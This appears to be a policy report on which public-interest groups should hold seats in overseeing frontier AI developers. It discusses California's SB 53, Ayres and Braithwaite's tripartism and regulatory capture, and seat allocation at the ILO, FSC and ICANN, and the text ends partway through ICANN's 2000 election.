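# Which Public Interests Get a Seat in Overseeing Frontier AI Developers

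## Frontier AI oversight and the groups that claim to speak for the public

Frontier AI oversight means setting limits on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models and checking whether they comply. Governments do part of this work, and the companies do much of it themselves. Many critics want others to take part on the public's behalf. In this report, such a participant is a public-interest party, and its recognised role in oversight is a seat. Many groups want a seat, but they would use it differently. An organisation worried about engineered pandemics and one fighting biased hiring software can both call the same model unsafe and mean unrelated things.

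In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), a founding member of the board that reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts argues for a layer of independent bodies "answerable only to the public interest". The article supports its distrust of companies and governments with two examples from the same few months. In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, dropped a commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. The US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some commentators read the designation as retaliation.

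Someone has to exercise powers such as dismissal on the public's behalf, though, and people disagree about what the public interest requires. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, observe that governments and AI companies both profess commitment to the public interest, and that the shared phrase hides the lack of any shared meaning beyond "more than private interests". People therefore also argue about who should decide. The regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave one well-known answer with tripartism, in which public-interest groups hold powers alongside the regulator and the firm, partly to guard against capture (when an overseer comes to serve the firm or some other narrow interest).

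### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. PBS gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as examples. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* counts five to eight companies that fall under the law.

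A safety framework is a developer's written plan for managing the gravest risks from its models. The developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and commits to certain safeguards if a model has them. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have such a framework, which must also cover the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release.

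The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a model that rejects thousands of loan applicants because of their race, and one that replaces all the clerks in an office. This choice of risks therefore favours some groups seeking a seat in oversight over others, even before any seats are assigned.

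Within that definition, the company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards. It can change them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law allows developers to make revisions like Anthropic's retreat of February 2026.

### What oversight consists of, and who does it

Oversight of a frontier AI developer consists of four jobs. Somebody sets the standard for what the developer must do or what its models must not be able to do. Somebody tests the models, and somebody checks whether the developer met the standard. Somebody may also have the power to stop a release or make the developer withdraw a model already in use.

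In December 2026, frontier AI developers still do most of their own oversight. They write the frameworks, run tests and decide when to release. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December, but the pledge remains voluntary, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The main federal arrangement in the United States is also voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Separately, a federal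 testing centre, CAISI, evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that earlier agreements of this kind with Anthropic and OpenAI did not let the public see the testing or cover every frontier company.

The word "voluntary" can mislead here. According to the same Congressional Research Service briefing, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. That is a halt, even if the executive order did not provide for one. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the whole arrangement as de facto licensing.

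California's SB 53 is legally binding, but its requirements are limited. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A large developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives no state official the power to halt a model. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California also does not require audits or set a safety standard that a model must meet before release. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and twelve co-authors defend the approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions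 and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Californian officials already want more, including state-set standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

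The European Commission has wider formal powers than California. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Brookings notes, however, that developers submit their safety frameworks privately to European regulators, whereas under California's rules they publish them on their websites.

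### The candidates

Catastrophic-risk safety organisations are mostly nonprofits that study or campaign about the worst outcomes, such as AI-assisted pandemics and systems that escape human control. Some can test models themselves. Civil-rights and AI ethics groups start from harms that particular people already face, such as discrimination and surveillance. Their claim does not depend on majority support. Cohen and Suzor argue that everyone has an interest in being free of harassment, but that a threat only a marginalised group experiences may never win a majority's attention in a poll.

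Unions speak for workers whose jobs AI may change or remove. The developers' employees have a separate claim, since they are often the first to see that something has gone wrong. Consumer advocates treat a chatbot like a car or a loan, as a product that should be safe and do what the seller promised. Scientific bodies, typically panels of researchers who summarize the evidence, base their claim on knowledge and usually do not speak for any particular group of people.

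People outside the United States use American models and are affected by them, but they cannot vote for the officials in Washington or Sacramento who oversee the companies. The last group is citizens chosen by lot. Organisers select ordinary people, usually in proportions that match the population, and give them time and expert help to study a question before they judge it.

Legislators have already had to choose among these groups. SB 53 provides for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, if the state funds it. The Secretary of Government Operations appoints four members from universities and national laboratories and four technologists. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and a Senate committee appoints three from ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest groups. The law reserves no seats for catastrophic-risk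 organisations, foreigners or citizens chosen by lot.

When California's Department of Technology reviews who should count as a frontier developer, the same law requires it to take account of stakeholders "including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". The department may also consult unions and consumer groups, but it doesn't have to. The law gives those groups named places in planning a computing cluster, but not in deciding which companies the safety rules cover, which is arguably the more important question.

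### What a seat can carry

The least a seat in oversight can provide is information, and even that is less common than it sounds. Californians can read a developer's safety framework, with redactions for trade secrets and security, but they cannot use the state's public records law to obtain incident reports. They get a yearly summary without names instead. At the federal level, outsiders cannot even read the rules. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a civil-society group, is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

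The next level of participation is consultation, in which the decision-maker hears a party and then decides alone. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude model, but the company framed the question and kept control over what to do with the answer. Cohen and Suzor doubt that such programmes disperse much power. They cite interview research with AI practitioners, which suggests that commercial laboratories tend to ask the public for quick comments on narrow points and seldom let it help define the problem. SB 53 contains a milder form of this imbalance. Any member of the public may report a safety incident, but the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's.

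A voting seat gives its holder a share in the decision, but how much power that brings depends on how many others vote. Two parents on a school's governing body of fifteen, for example, can lose every vote. A blocking seat is stronger because its holder can stop a decision that everyone else supports. One body can hold different powers over different matters. Meta must obey its Oversight Board on individual posts, and it restored an anti-scam video by the Taiwanese authorities after the board overruled its removal. On general policy, the board can only make recommendations, which Meta may decline, though the board publishes an assessment of Meta's response.

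Neither the executive order nor SB 53 gives an outside group a vote or a veto over a frontier developer. Under the California law, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, so a union or civil-rights group that finds a developer violating its own framework can report the violation but must rely on the Attorney General to act.

### Four tests for whoever sits there

The first test is whether the people in question authorised this party to speak for them, by voting, by joining, or through someone they elected. Tenants who elect the chair of their association have authorised the chair to argue with the landlord for them. A tenant who writes to the same landlord without being chosen by the others may be right, but speaks only for their own household.

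Accountability concerns what happens after someone is given authority. The treasurer of a village hall presents the accounts once a year, and the meeting can remove the treasurer. Authorisation does not guarantee accountability, since an elected president may properly appoint a judge for life, leaving voters with almost no control over the judge. Accountability can also work without a vote. Cohen and Suzor want the public to be able to challenge an AI company's decisions from outside as well, which they say would require the capacity to organise, a separation of powers within the governance of AI, and information that does not come from the company.

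Competence means being able to judge the matter at hand. Nobody is competent in everything, so the test of competence has to depend on the question. Members of a passengers' association cannot read a flight recorder as an air-accident investigator can, but they may know far more about getting two small children out of a cabin full of smoke.

A party is independent if nobody with a stake in the decision can distort its judgement. A house surveyor who relies on the seller's agent for work, for example, has a reason to overlook damp. Meta chose many of the Oversight Board's first members and is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it, although the board now recruits its own members. The founding member writing in Just Security maintains that the money has not compromised the board, which may be true, but a board member is poorly placed to settle the question.

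Careers matter as much as funding. According to the author notes in Ziosi, one of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. This shows how small the pool of qualified people is and how readily they move between judging the companies, regulating them and working for them, though it doesn't show bias in the report.

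The tests can conflict. Suppose a town's water board has two outside members and must decide whether to switch to a cheaper disinfectant. Residents elected one, a retired bus driver who faces re-election next year and cannot follow the toxicology. The board recruited the other, a toxicologist. She can estimate the dose at which the by-products begin to harm infants, but residents did not choose her and cannot remove her. If the two disagree, the driver does better on authorisation and accountability, while the toxicologist does better on competence.

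Splitting the question helps up to a point. The toxicologist can estimate the harm, and the driver can decide how much risk a lower bill is worth. But the driver knows about the harm only from the toxicologist's briefing, so anything the toxicologist leaves out can't inform the vote. Her independence is also in doubt if she spent ten years working for a disinfectant manufacturer, which is where people gain this expertise.

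In SB 53, elected legislators set the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The specialists who judge whether a particular model comes near that threshold mostly work for the developer or need its permission to examine the model.

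## Ayres and Braithwaite's third party in regulation

Regulators depended on the goodwill of the companies they regulate long before AI. Ayres and Braithwaite based their theory of tripartism on that dependence in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which extended their article *Tripartism* (1991). They had in mind fields such as pollution, workplace safety and nursing homes, where a regulator and a firm may deal with each other for decades.

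Ayres and Braithwaite start with an earlier study of ninety-six Australian regulatory agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky. Agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they dealt with few companies or a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and when many inspectors had come from the industry. These findings are consistent with capture, but also with cooperation between two parties who expect to meet again and have learned to work together. Ayres and Braithwaite think the same conditions produce both. Police corruption follows a similar pattern. It is more common in squads that police gambling or prostitution than among detectives who investigate burglaries, because the owner of a gambling house can pay the same officer every month.

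The usual remedies for capture also damage cooperation. Moving inspectors around every year makes them harder to bribe, but they never get to know the plant. Inspectors tied to a rulebook cannot accept a cheaper and better way of cutting pollution. Reiss (2012) argues that whether a close relationship between industry and regulator serves the public is an empirical question. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep that relationship close while guarding against capture.

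### The game between firm and regulator

Ayres and Braithwaite borrow a model of pollution control from the regulation scholar John Scholz. A firm can comply in good faith or evade the rules. The agency can enforce flexibly, overlooking technical breaches, or insist on the letter of the law. The figures below show how much sulfur the firm removes each year and what it pays in compliance costs and penalties.

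| | Agency enforces flexibly | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

In the top left cell, the firm installs an inventive production process and the agency does not ask for the scrubber that the rules prescribe. In the top right, the agency lets the firm install the new process and then demands the scrubber too.

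Each side gains by being tough, whatever the other does. Strict enforcement removes 25 more tons whether or not the firm complies, and evasion saves the firm $1 million whether or not the agency is strict. If they meet only once, the agency is strict and the firm evades, which puts them in the bottom right cell, with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would have preferred the top left cell, where the agency is lenient and the firm complies.

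The firm and the agency can sustain cooperation if they meet repeatedly. Each side can play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the other side cheats, retaliating, and then forgiving once the other side cooperates again. This works only if both care enough about the future. T is the payoff from exploiting a cooperative opponent, R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P is the payoff when both are tough, and S is the payoff to a side that cooperates while the other cheats. Tit-for-tat holds if the weight each side gives the next round, relative to this one, is greater than both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With the figures in the table, both fractions equal one half for the firm and for the agency. The weight falls when either side doubts that there will be a next round, so rotating the inspectors makes cooperation harder.

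### Three kinds of capture, one of them good

Ayres and Braithwaite treat capture as a change in what the regulator cares about. They measure it with a number, α, between 0 and 1:

regulator's payoff = α × (firm's payoff) + (1 − α) × (public's payoff)

When α is 0, the regulator ignores the firm's interests, and when α is 1, it cares only about them. As α rises, the regulator has less reason to treat a cooperative firm harshly, because it gives more weight to the firm's losses. It also becomes more willing to leave cheating unpunished, because it gives more weight to what the firm gains from it.

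The effect of capture depends on its degree, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that each side, before any capture, scores T = 10, R = 8, P = 6 and S = 0. A regulator that gives the firm's interests a weight of 0.3 gets 7 from treating a cooperative firm harshly (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) and 8 from cooperating, so it cooperates. It gets 3 from tolerating a firm that breaks the law and 6 from punishing it, so it still punishes. At a weight of 0.7, tolerating the violation is worth 7, which is more than the 6 from punishing it, so the firm can break the law without being punished.

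Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish kinds of capture by how the regulator and the firm behave before and after it. In *efficient capture*, both had been tough and they begin to cooperate. In *inefficient capture*, they had been cooperating, but the firm starts to cheat and the regulator does nothing. *Zero-sum capture* also ends with unpunished cheating, but it begins with both sides being tough. The firm gains and the public loses. The gain could in theory exceed the loss, but Ayres and Braithwaite expect the loss to be larger in many cases, such as pollution. In the invented example, the firm gains 4 and the public loses 6. The cheating firm also gains an advantage over firms that obey the law.

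Efficient capture is desirable because the uncaptured regulator ignores the firm's welfare. In the pollution table, a regulator that forces the scrubber on a cooperative firm removes 25 more tons of sulfur from the air and costs the firm another $2 million, but the uncaptured regulator considers only the tons. At α = 0.5, the regulator gives the firm's interests equal weight and so seeks the largest total. Ayres and Braithwaite prove that efficient capture always becomes possible below that point, at α = (T − R)/(T − S), which is 0.2 in the example. The regulator stops punishing cheats at α = (P − S)/(T − S), which is 0.6 here. With other payoffs, the second threshold can be lower than the first, and the regulator then stops punishing cheats before it starts treating cooperative firms reasonably.

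This result is surprising largely because of the word "capture". Most people would call a regulator fair if it declined to demand a redundant scrubber. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest, and by that definition efficient capture isn't capture at all. The result still matters for choosing a public-interest party, since one that gives no weight to a developer's costs may do real damage. Ayres and Braithwaite also hold that a regulator who takes a bribe has acted corruptly, even if the bribe leads to a reasonable decision.

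Ayres and Braithwaite believe that most firms and agencies already cooperate. A third of the ninety-six Australian agencies had not brought a prosecution in three years. Ayres and Braithwaite think regulators more often fail by not retaliating when a firm cheats, and they designed the third party to correct this.

### What the group's powers change

Tripartism gives a public-interest group three powers. The group and all its members can see all the information the regulator has. It takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm. It can sue or prosecute under the statute just as the regulator can. In a factory, an elected safety representative would walk round with the government inspector, question the findings at the closing meeting, receive the report, and take the employer to court if the inspector wrongly let a dangerous machine run. Most Australian states had passed reforms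 along these lines by the time of the book.

The right to sue changes the firm's calculation most directly. If the firm cheats and a captured regulator looks away, a third-party group with this right can bring the case itself. If the court is honest, the firm then faces the punishment it captured the regulator to avoid. Without such a group, the firm would keep its gains. The firm must therefore capture the group as well as the regulator, and if several groups can each sue, it must capture all of them.

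The firm's costs therefore rise with each group while its gains stay the same. In the invented example, the firm gains 2 by moving from cooperation to unpunished cheating. If capturing each overseer costs 1.5, capturing the regulator alone is worthwhile. Capturing one group as well raises the cost to 3, so the firm would do better to obey the law. Some activists also cannot be bribed. Ayres and Braithwaite ask what company would be foolish enough to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner.

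The right to information determines whether the group uses its lawsuits well. An uninformed group will sometimes attack a firm that is complying and sometimes trust one that is cheating. Both mistakes weaken the firm's reason to comply. Under the payoffs above, a group that knows nothing should attack every time, because attacking scores higher whether the firm is complying (10 rather than 8) or cheating (6 rather than 0).

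A public interest group that takes part in negotiations can influence a decision before anyone has spent money on it. Suppose an agency and a firm agree on a pollution plan, and the firm buys the equipment. An environmental group then learns of the plan and protests until the agency imposes a second set of demands. The firm has paid twice and will be slower to cooperate next time. If the group had taken part in the negotiations, it might have objected earlier or accepted the plan. Its presence also helps a regulator be firm without damaging its relationship with the company, because the regulator can point out that the group will sue if the regulator does not act.

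The book draws some evidence for joint negotiation from Joseph Rees's study of workplace-safety committees in the United States. The programme's designers estimated that enforcing the official rules could prevent only 40 to 60 per cent of the injuries that led to lost working time. On the committees, labour and management settled most problems quickly, whether or not a rule covered them. When they seriously disagreed, however, both turned to the rulebook. Managers sometimes just announced what it required, and the workers deferred even though they sat on the committees. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore think the group must have the right to go to court before anyone will take it seriously in negotiation. California's SB 53 reserves that right for the Attorney General.

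Ayres and Braithwaite present tripartism mainly as a way of enforcing laws that a legislature has already settled. They say its simplest version would include too few groups if it were used to write the rules. This limits how far the theory applies to frontier AI, where developers still choose many of their own danger thresholds. A group that helped set those thresholds would be making policy, and would need a stronger claim to speak for the public than one that checked whether a company had kept to them.

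### Choosing the group

In the simplest version, the state or a council of public-interest groups selects one group for each field, and that group elects its negotiator. Ayres and Braithwaite prefer a single group where possible because it causes less delay and makes real discussion more likely than including many rival groups.

Ayres and Braithwaite refuse to define the public interest in advance. They look for the group best placed to fight for the interest that a particular law protects, and they expect that group will usually have private interests of its own. A trade union might fill this role for workplace safety. An association of car-rental companies might fill it for car quality, since its members buy many cars and suffer when the cars break down. Flour millers might be the best check on a deal that keeps wheat prices high.

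Letting the state choose the group allows a government to pick a critic it finds convenient. Notes in the book and in *Tripartism* describe two alternatives from other scholars. Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers would have political parties say in their election platforms which groups they would recognise, and on what terms. Philippe Schmitter would give every citizen a voucher to assign to a group. Each voucher would bring the group public money, and the state could then favour the groups that collected the most vouchers. Either method would give a group some of the authorisation that a self-appointed group lacks, but wouldn't show voters whether the group was competent.

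Ayres and Braithwaite add that the state should give no power to a group without a democratic constitution, and should be ready to replace a group that is losing support with one that is gaining it. That would exclude many expert nonprofits that have a board and donors but no voting members. It would also favour popular groups over those that speak for small minorities, which is a problem for anyone who agrees with Cohen and Suzor that a poll can overlook serious harms.

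### Zealous groups and weak ones

Ayres and Braithwaite worry most about zealous groups, which attack even firms that are complying. One such group can wreck cooperation because it can sue alone. Conflict may also benefit the group or its leaders. An environmental group that thrives on conflict may lose donors if it becomes conciliatory, and a union leader can win votes with a glorious strike that gains nothing. Some leaders use their group as a route into party politics.

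A study by Scholz seemed to support the worry. He compared workplace-safety enforcement in thirty-four American states and found it less effective where labour was more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints filed per worker, and poor enforcement may itself cause complaints. Filing a complaint is also very different from having a place in negotiations.

Ayres and Braithwaite answer that exclusion makes groups zealous. A group that cannot influence the outcome can offer its members only a symbolic victory, and one that may never get another chance has good reason to take what it can now. A group with information and a continuing role has something to lose. Ayres and Braithwaite cite the powerful union federations of Australia and Sweden, which usually bargained for lasting gains. The evidence is thin. For the Australian federation, it rests on one author's observation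 of its leaders over four years of meetings of a government advisory council. The federations may also have been moderate for other reasons, such as their size or their ties to governing parties.

The studies of workplace safety that Ayres and Braithwaite cite suggest that weakness and apathy are more common than zealotry. American insurance regulation offers another example. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the state regulators, runs a programme for consumer representatives. According to ThinkAdvisor's *LTCI Watch* (2015), the NAIC picks the representatives and pays the expenses of those who need help. In PropertyCasualty360's *Consumer Rep Complains He's Outgunned By Insurers* (2009), a representative named Birnbaum put the programme's budget at $120,000, less than the salary of one industry lobbyist. Most of his colleagues were volunteers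 with other jobs. The programme was still running in 2025, when the NAIC named 23 funded representatives, but a larger number of part-time advocates may still be no match for full-time lobbyists.

Schwarcz's *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (2014) distinguishes programmes of this kind, which strengthen outside groups, from independent government offices that argue the public's case in regulatory hearings. A government office can have salaried experts, while outside groups are freer to criticise the state. Ayres and Braithwaite want the state to pay for technical and legal help for weak groups, which could narrow the gap in expertise but would make the groups dependent on the state for money.

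### Contestability as a guard on the guardian

Regulated firms have reason to capture a group with these powers. A second body appointed to watch the group would itself need watching, and so on without end. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose contestability, an idea from economics. In some markets, a single seller keeps prices low because a competitor could easily enter and take its customers. Similarly, a group that holds a seat should behave well if a rival could easily replace it.

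The threat can come from inside the group, when members vote out a leader who has grown too friendly with the firm, or from outside, when another organisation asks the state for the role. If the firm wins over all the existing groups, disappointed members can found a new one. Ayres and Braithwaite say that with perfect contestability, the firm would always have more people to bribe.

Ayres and Braithwaite do not expect most citizens to take part regularly, but a few interested people have to read the minutes and raise the alarm. Braithwaite had seen this work in the early 1980s as head of the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, which placed representatives on about fifty committees writing product standards. Few consumers read the representatives' reports, but former representatives did, and they occasionally got a successor removed. The federation turned down places on other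 committees but asked for their drafts and minutes, so that those committees knew it could join later.

The analogy also shares a weakness with the theory of contestable markets. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that few real markets are contestable, and that studies of American airline routes, once a favourite example of the theory, contradicted it. They reply that failure in markets proves nothing about politics, but similar barriers can arise there. A challenger to a body that checks frontier models would need scarce experts who can judge those models. It would also need access to the same information as the incumbent. Ayres and Braithwaite say this would be impossible in a field as secret as chemical weapons, and it may also be impossible for some findings about AI.

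### The 1993 objection and later work on capture

*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, published in the political theory journal *Critical Review* in 1993, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite's theory does not take seriously enough the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups". On this view, adding another group to the process is unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare.

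Ayres and Braithwaite anticipate part of this. They expect most of their groups to have private interests, and they discuss leaders who serve a political party or their own careers. They also accept that capture may happen without lobbying, because inspectors may dislike conflict or have absorbed the belief that whatever helps business helps the country. As a remedy, they propose open information, rival groups ready to take over the role, and a shared professional culture that shames people who let cheats off.

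This answer works better against bribery than against subtle influence. Members who learn of a secret payment will object, but they may see nothing wrong with a leader's assumptions if they share them. Rivals trained in the same places may share them too. Schwarcz describes another kind of influence, in which an industry floods the regulator with more information than it can absorb. A group with a right to everything the regulator receives would be overwhelmed as well.

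Later research has made the size of the problem less clear. Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars often diagnose capture from a suggestive story, or simply because a firm benefited. They ask for a stated view of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it, and evidence that the industry deliberately acted to cause the shift. They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off abolishing or completely replacing the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good. The cases in their volume, drawn mostly from American agencies, look more like weak capture. If that is typical, a third party would usually be improving a regulator that already works to some extent, so there would be less benefit to weigh against the trouble it brings. Carpenter and Moss add that unions and activists can also capture regulation, by pushing it towards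 something they value more than the public does.

Wansley (2019) gives a more hopeful account of interest groups. He traces American regulation of climate change, air bags and toxic waste to earlier laws that had strengthened rivals of the dominant industries. Those industries could block the regulation itself but had failed to stop the earlier laws, whose effects took time to appear. This supports the idea that giving power to a new group can change what regulators later do. But by calling the process "virtuous capture", Wansley concedes much of what the 1993 critic feared, since the new group gets its way by gaining influence of its own.

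Ayres and Braithwaite called their case purely theoretical and said their proposal was not ready to put into practice without detailed study of each field.

### One watchdog or several

Ayres and Braithwaite's argument that extra groups make capture harder assumes that the firm has to capture each one separately. An example shows how much the argument depends on this assumption. Suppose three watchdogs oversee a firm, each has a 50 per cent chance of being captured, and any one of them can blow the whistle.

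- **If the three are independent**, the chance that the firm captures all of them is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent.
- **If one funder decides for all three**, they stand or fall together, and the chance is 50 per cent.

In the second case, the three watchdogs protect the public no better than one would. Adding a fourth would halve the risk if the watchdogs were independent, but would not reduce it if they all shared the same funder.

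Partial dependence matters too. Suppose the common funder dictates the result one time in five, and otherwise the three act independently. The chance of losing all three is then 20 per cent (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 12.5). With ten watchdogs it would still be about 10 per cent, nearly all of it due to the funder. Watchdogs may also become lenient together if their staff all hope to work for the same few companies, or if they all rely on the developer's own test results. Before counting AI safety groups as separate checks, it is therefore worth finding out how far they share funders.

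The figure of 12.5 per cent also depends on each watchdog being able to act alone. If the three shared a seat and decided by majority, the firm would need to capture only two, and it would have a 50 per cent chance of doing so even if the capture of each were independent of the others. But separate powers also let any overzealous group sue a firm that is obeying the law. If each of three independent groups had a 20 per cent chance of doing this, there would be a 49 per cent chance that at least one would sue.

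In a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite asks for "some third party (or a number of them)", which leaves open how many there should be. The arithmetic suggests dividing the powers. Several groups with different funders and different sources of information could each have the right to see the evidence and bring a case, and courts could dismiss the bad cases. One or a few of these groups could negotiate, since having many parties causes the most delay at that stage. The others would know enough to notice if the negotiator became too lenient, and could apply to replace it.

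## How the ILO, the Forest Stewardship Council, ICANN and the Global Network Initiative divide seats

When several groups share a role in oversight, rules must set how many seats each group gets, who fills them and how many votes it takes to act. Ayres and Braithwaite said little about this because they preferred one group for each field. Four older bodies have had to write such rules. The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency for labour standards. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) runs a certification scheme for wood and paper from responsibly managed forests. ICANN coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) brings technology companies together with human-rights groups, academics and investors to protect privacy and free expression online.

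### Governments, employers and workers at the ILO

Each member state sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference. Two represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers. The government nominates all four, but it must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations on each side. Delegates vote individually, so a worker delegate can vote against the government that nominated her.

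A smaller Governing Body runs the ILO between conferences. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* gives it 56 members: 28 representing governments, 14 representing employers and 14 representing workers. The employer and worker delegates at the conference each elect their own side's members. Ten government seats go to the states "of chief industrial importance", and the other governments choose who fills the remaining 18.

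If everyone votes, a majority is 29 votes. Employers and workers have 28 between them, so even when they all agree, they need at least one government. The 28 governments are also one vote short of a majority. When all the workers oppose all the employers, either side needs 15 of the 28 governments to win. In practice, governments therefore settle most disputes between the other two groups.

At the conference, a new labour convention needs two thirds of the votes cast. Employers hold a quarter of the votes, so they can block a convention only if roughly one in six government delegates vote with them.

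The ILO's Governing Body has grown, but its proportions have not changed. Calisphere's *The Governing Body*, an early description, lists twelve government members, six employers and six workers. *Who Decides?* (2019), a study of representation at the ILO, counts 122 members, including 66 deputies. Consumer and environmental groups still cannot apply for a vote because the constitution recognises only three kinds of delegate. Non-union workers have no separate seat either, although they are the majority of the workforce in many countries.

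### Open entry and fixed weights at the FSC

The FSC lets any individual or organisation apply to join. Its highest authority is a general assembly of all members, who sit in three chambers under the current statutes (FSC, 2026). The economic chamber includes timber companies, retailers, consultants and certifiers. The social chamber includes unions, development charities and many Indigenous organisations, and the environmental chamber includes conservation groups. Each chamber has a third of the votes, however many members it has.

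Within each chamber, members from the global north and global south each have half the votes, regardless of their numbers. This creates six sub-chambers, each with a sixth of the total vote. Individuals together can hold no more than 10 per cent of a sub-chamber's voting weight, and organisations hold the rest. The United Nations also looks for regional balance in its new scientific panel on AI.

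Suppose the southern half of the social chamber has 50 organisations and 200 individuals. The organisations share 15 per cent of the assembly's total vote, or 0.3 per cent each. The individuals share about 1.7 per cent, or less than 0.01 per cent each, so one organisation counts as much as 36 individuals. If another 50 organisations join, each organisation's weight falls by half and the weights in the other sub-chambers stay the same. A timber company therefore can't increase its side's share of the vote by persuading a hundred suppliers to sign up, because they would only dilute the votes of other companies.

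A motion needs more than half the votes in every chamber and two thirds of the votes overall. A motion that wins 60 per cent in all three chambers fails because it falls short of two thirds overall. A motion that wins 100 per cent of the environmental chamber, 90 per cent of the social chamber and 45 per cent of the economic chamber has 78 per cent overall, but it fails because the economic chamber is below half. If one chamber only narrowly supports a motion, the other two must average about 75 per cent support for it to pass.

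The north–south division makes blocking easier than it first appears. If all the southern members of one chamber vote no and all the northern members vote yes, that chamber is tied and the motion fails, so a united sub-chamber can stop a motion with a sixth of the total vote. Few regulators would give critics that much power. The drawback is that a sub-chamber of timber companies has it too.

The twelve-member board is divided the same way. The assembly elects four directors from each chamber, two northern and two southern, for four-year terms. When the board cannot reach consensus, a decision needs seven votes, including at least two from each chamber. The statutes bar certification companies, government-owned bodies and trade associations from the board, although all three can be FSC members. The board cannot change a motion the assembly has passed, and must report on how it is carrying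 the motion out.

The FSC's board decides which chamber an applicant belongs in. A consultant who depends on contracts from logging companies could weaken the environmental chamber from inside, so the statutes require the board to consider an applicant's interests and experience, and to place researchers according to what they mainly study.

Any fixed set of categories can split a group's votes, as the FSC's chambers do with Indigenous peoples. Their organisations can fall into the social, economic or environmental chamber depending on what they do. Members proposed a fourth, Indigenous chamber for the assembly of October 2025 in Panama. The rules barred new motions during that week, and FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) proposed an exception for this subject alone. The members' proposal is on the full list in FSC's *Motions Outcomes* but not among the motions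 that the FSC later announced as passed. The existing chambers would have had to approve the change. Having four equal chambers would have reduced each existing chamber's share of the votes from a third to a quarter and given one more group a veto.

### ICANN's public election and what replaced it

ICANN is a private nonprofit in California, but its decisions affect anyone who uses a web address. In May 2000, it began preparing to let the public elect five of its directors in a worldwide online vote (Olavsrud, 2000, *ICANN Appoints Election, Nominating Committees*). Each director would represent one region: Africa, Asia and the Pacific, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, or North America. A committee would propose candidates, and people who had signed up as members would vote.

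About 34,000 people voted that October. European voters elected Andy Müller-Maguhn, a spokesman for the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club. North American voters elected Karl Auerbach, an engineer and persistent critic of ICANN.

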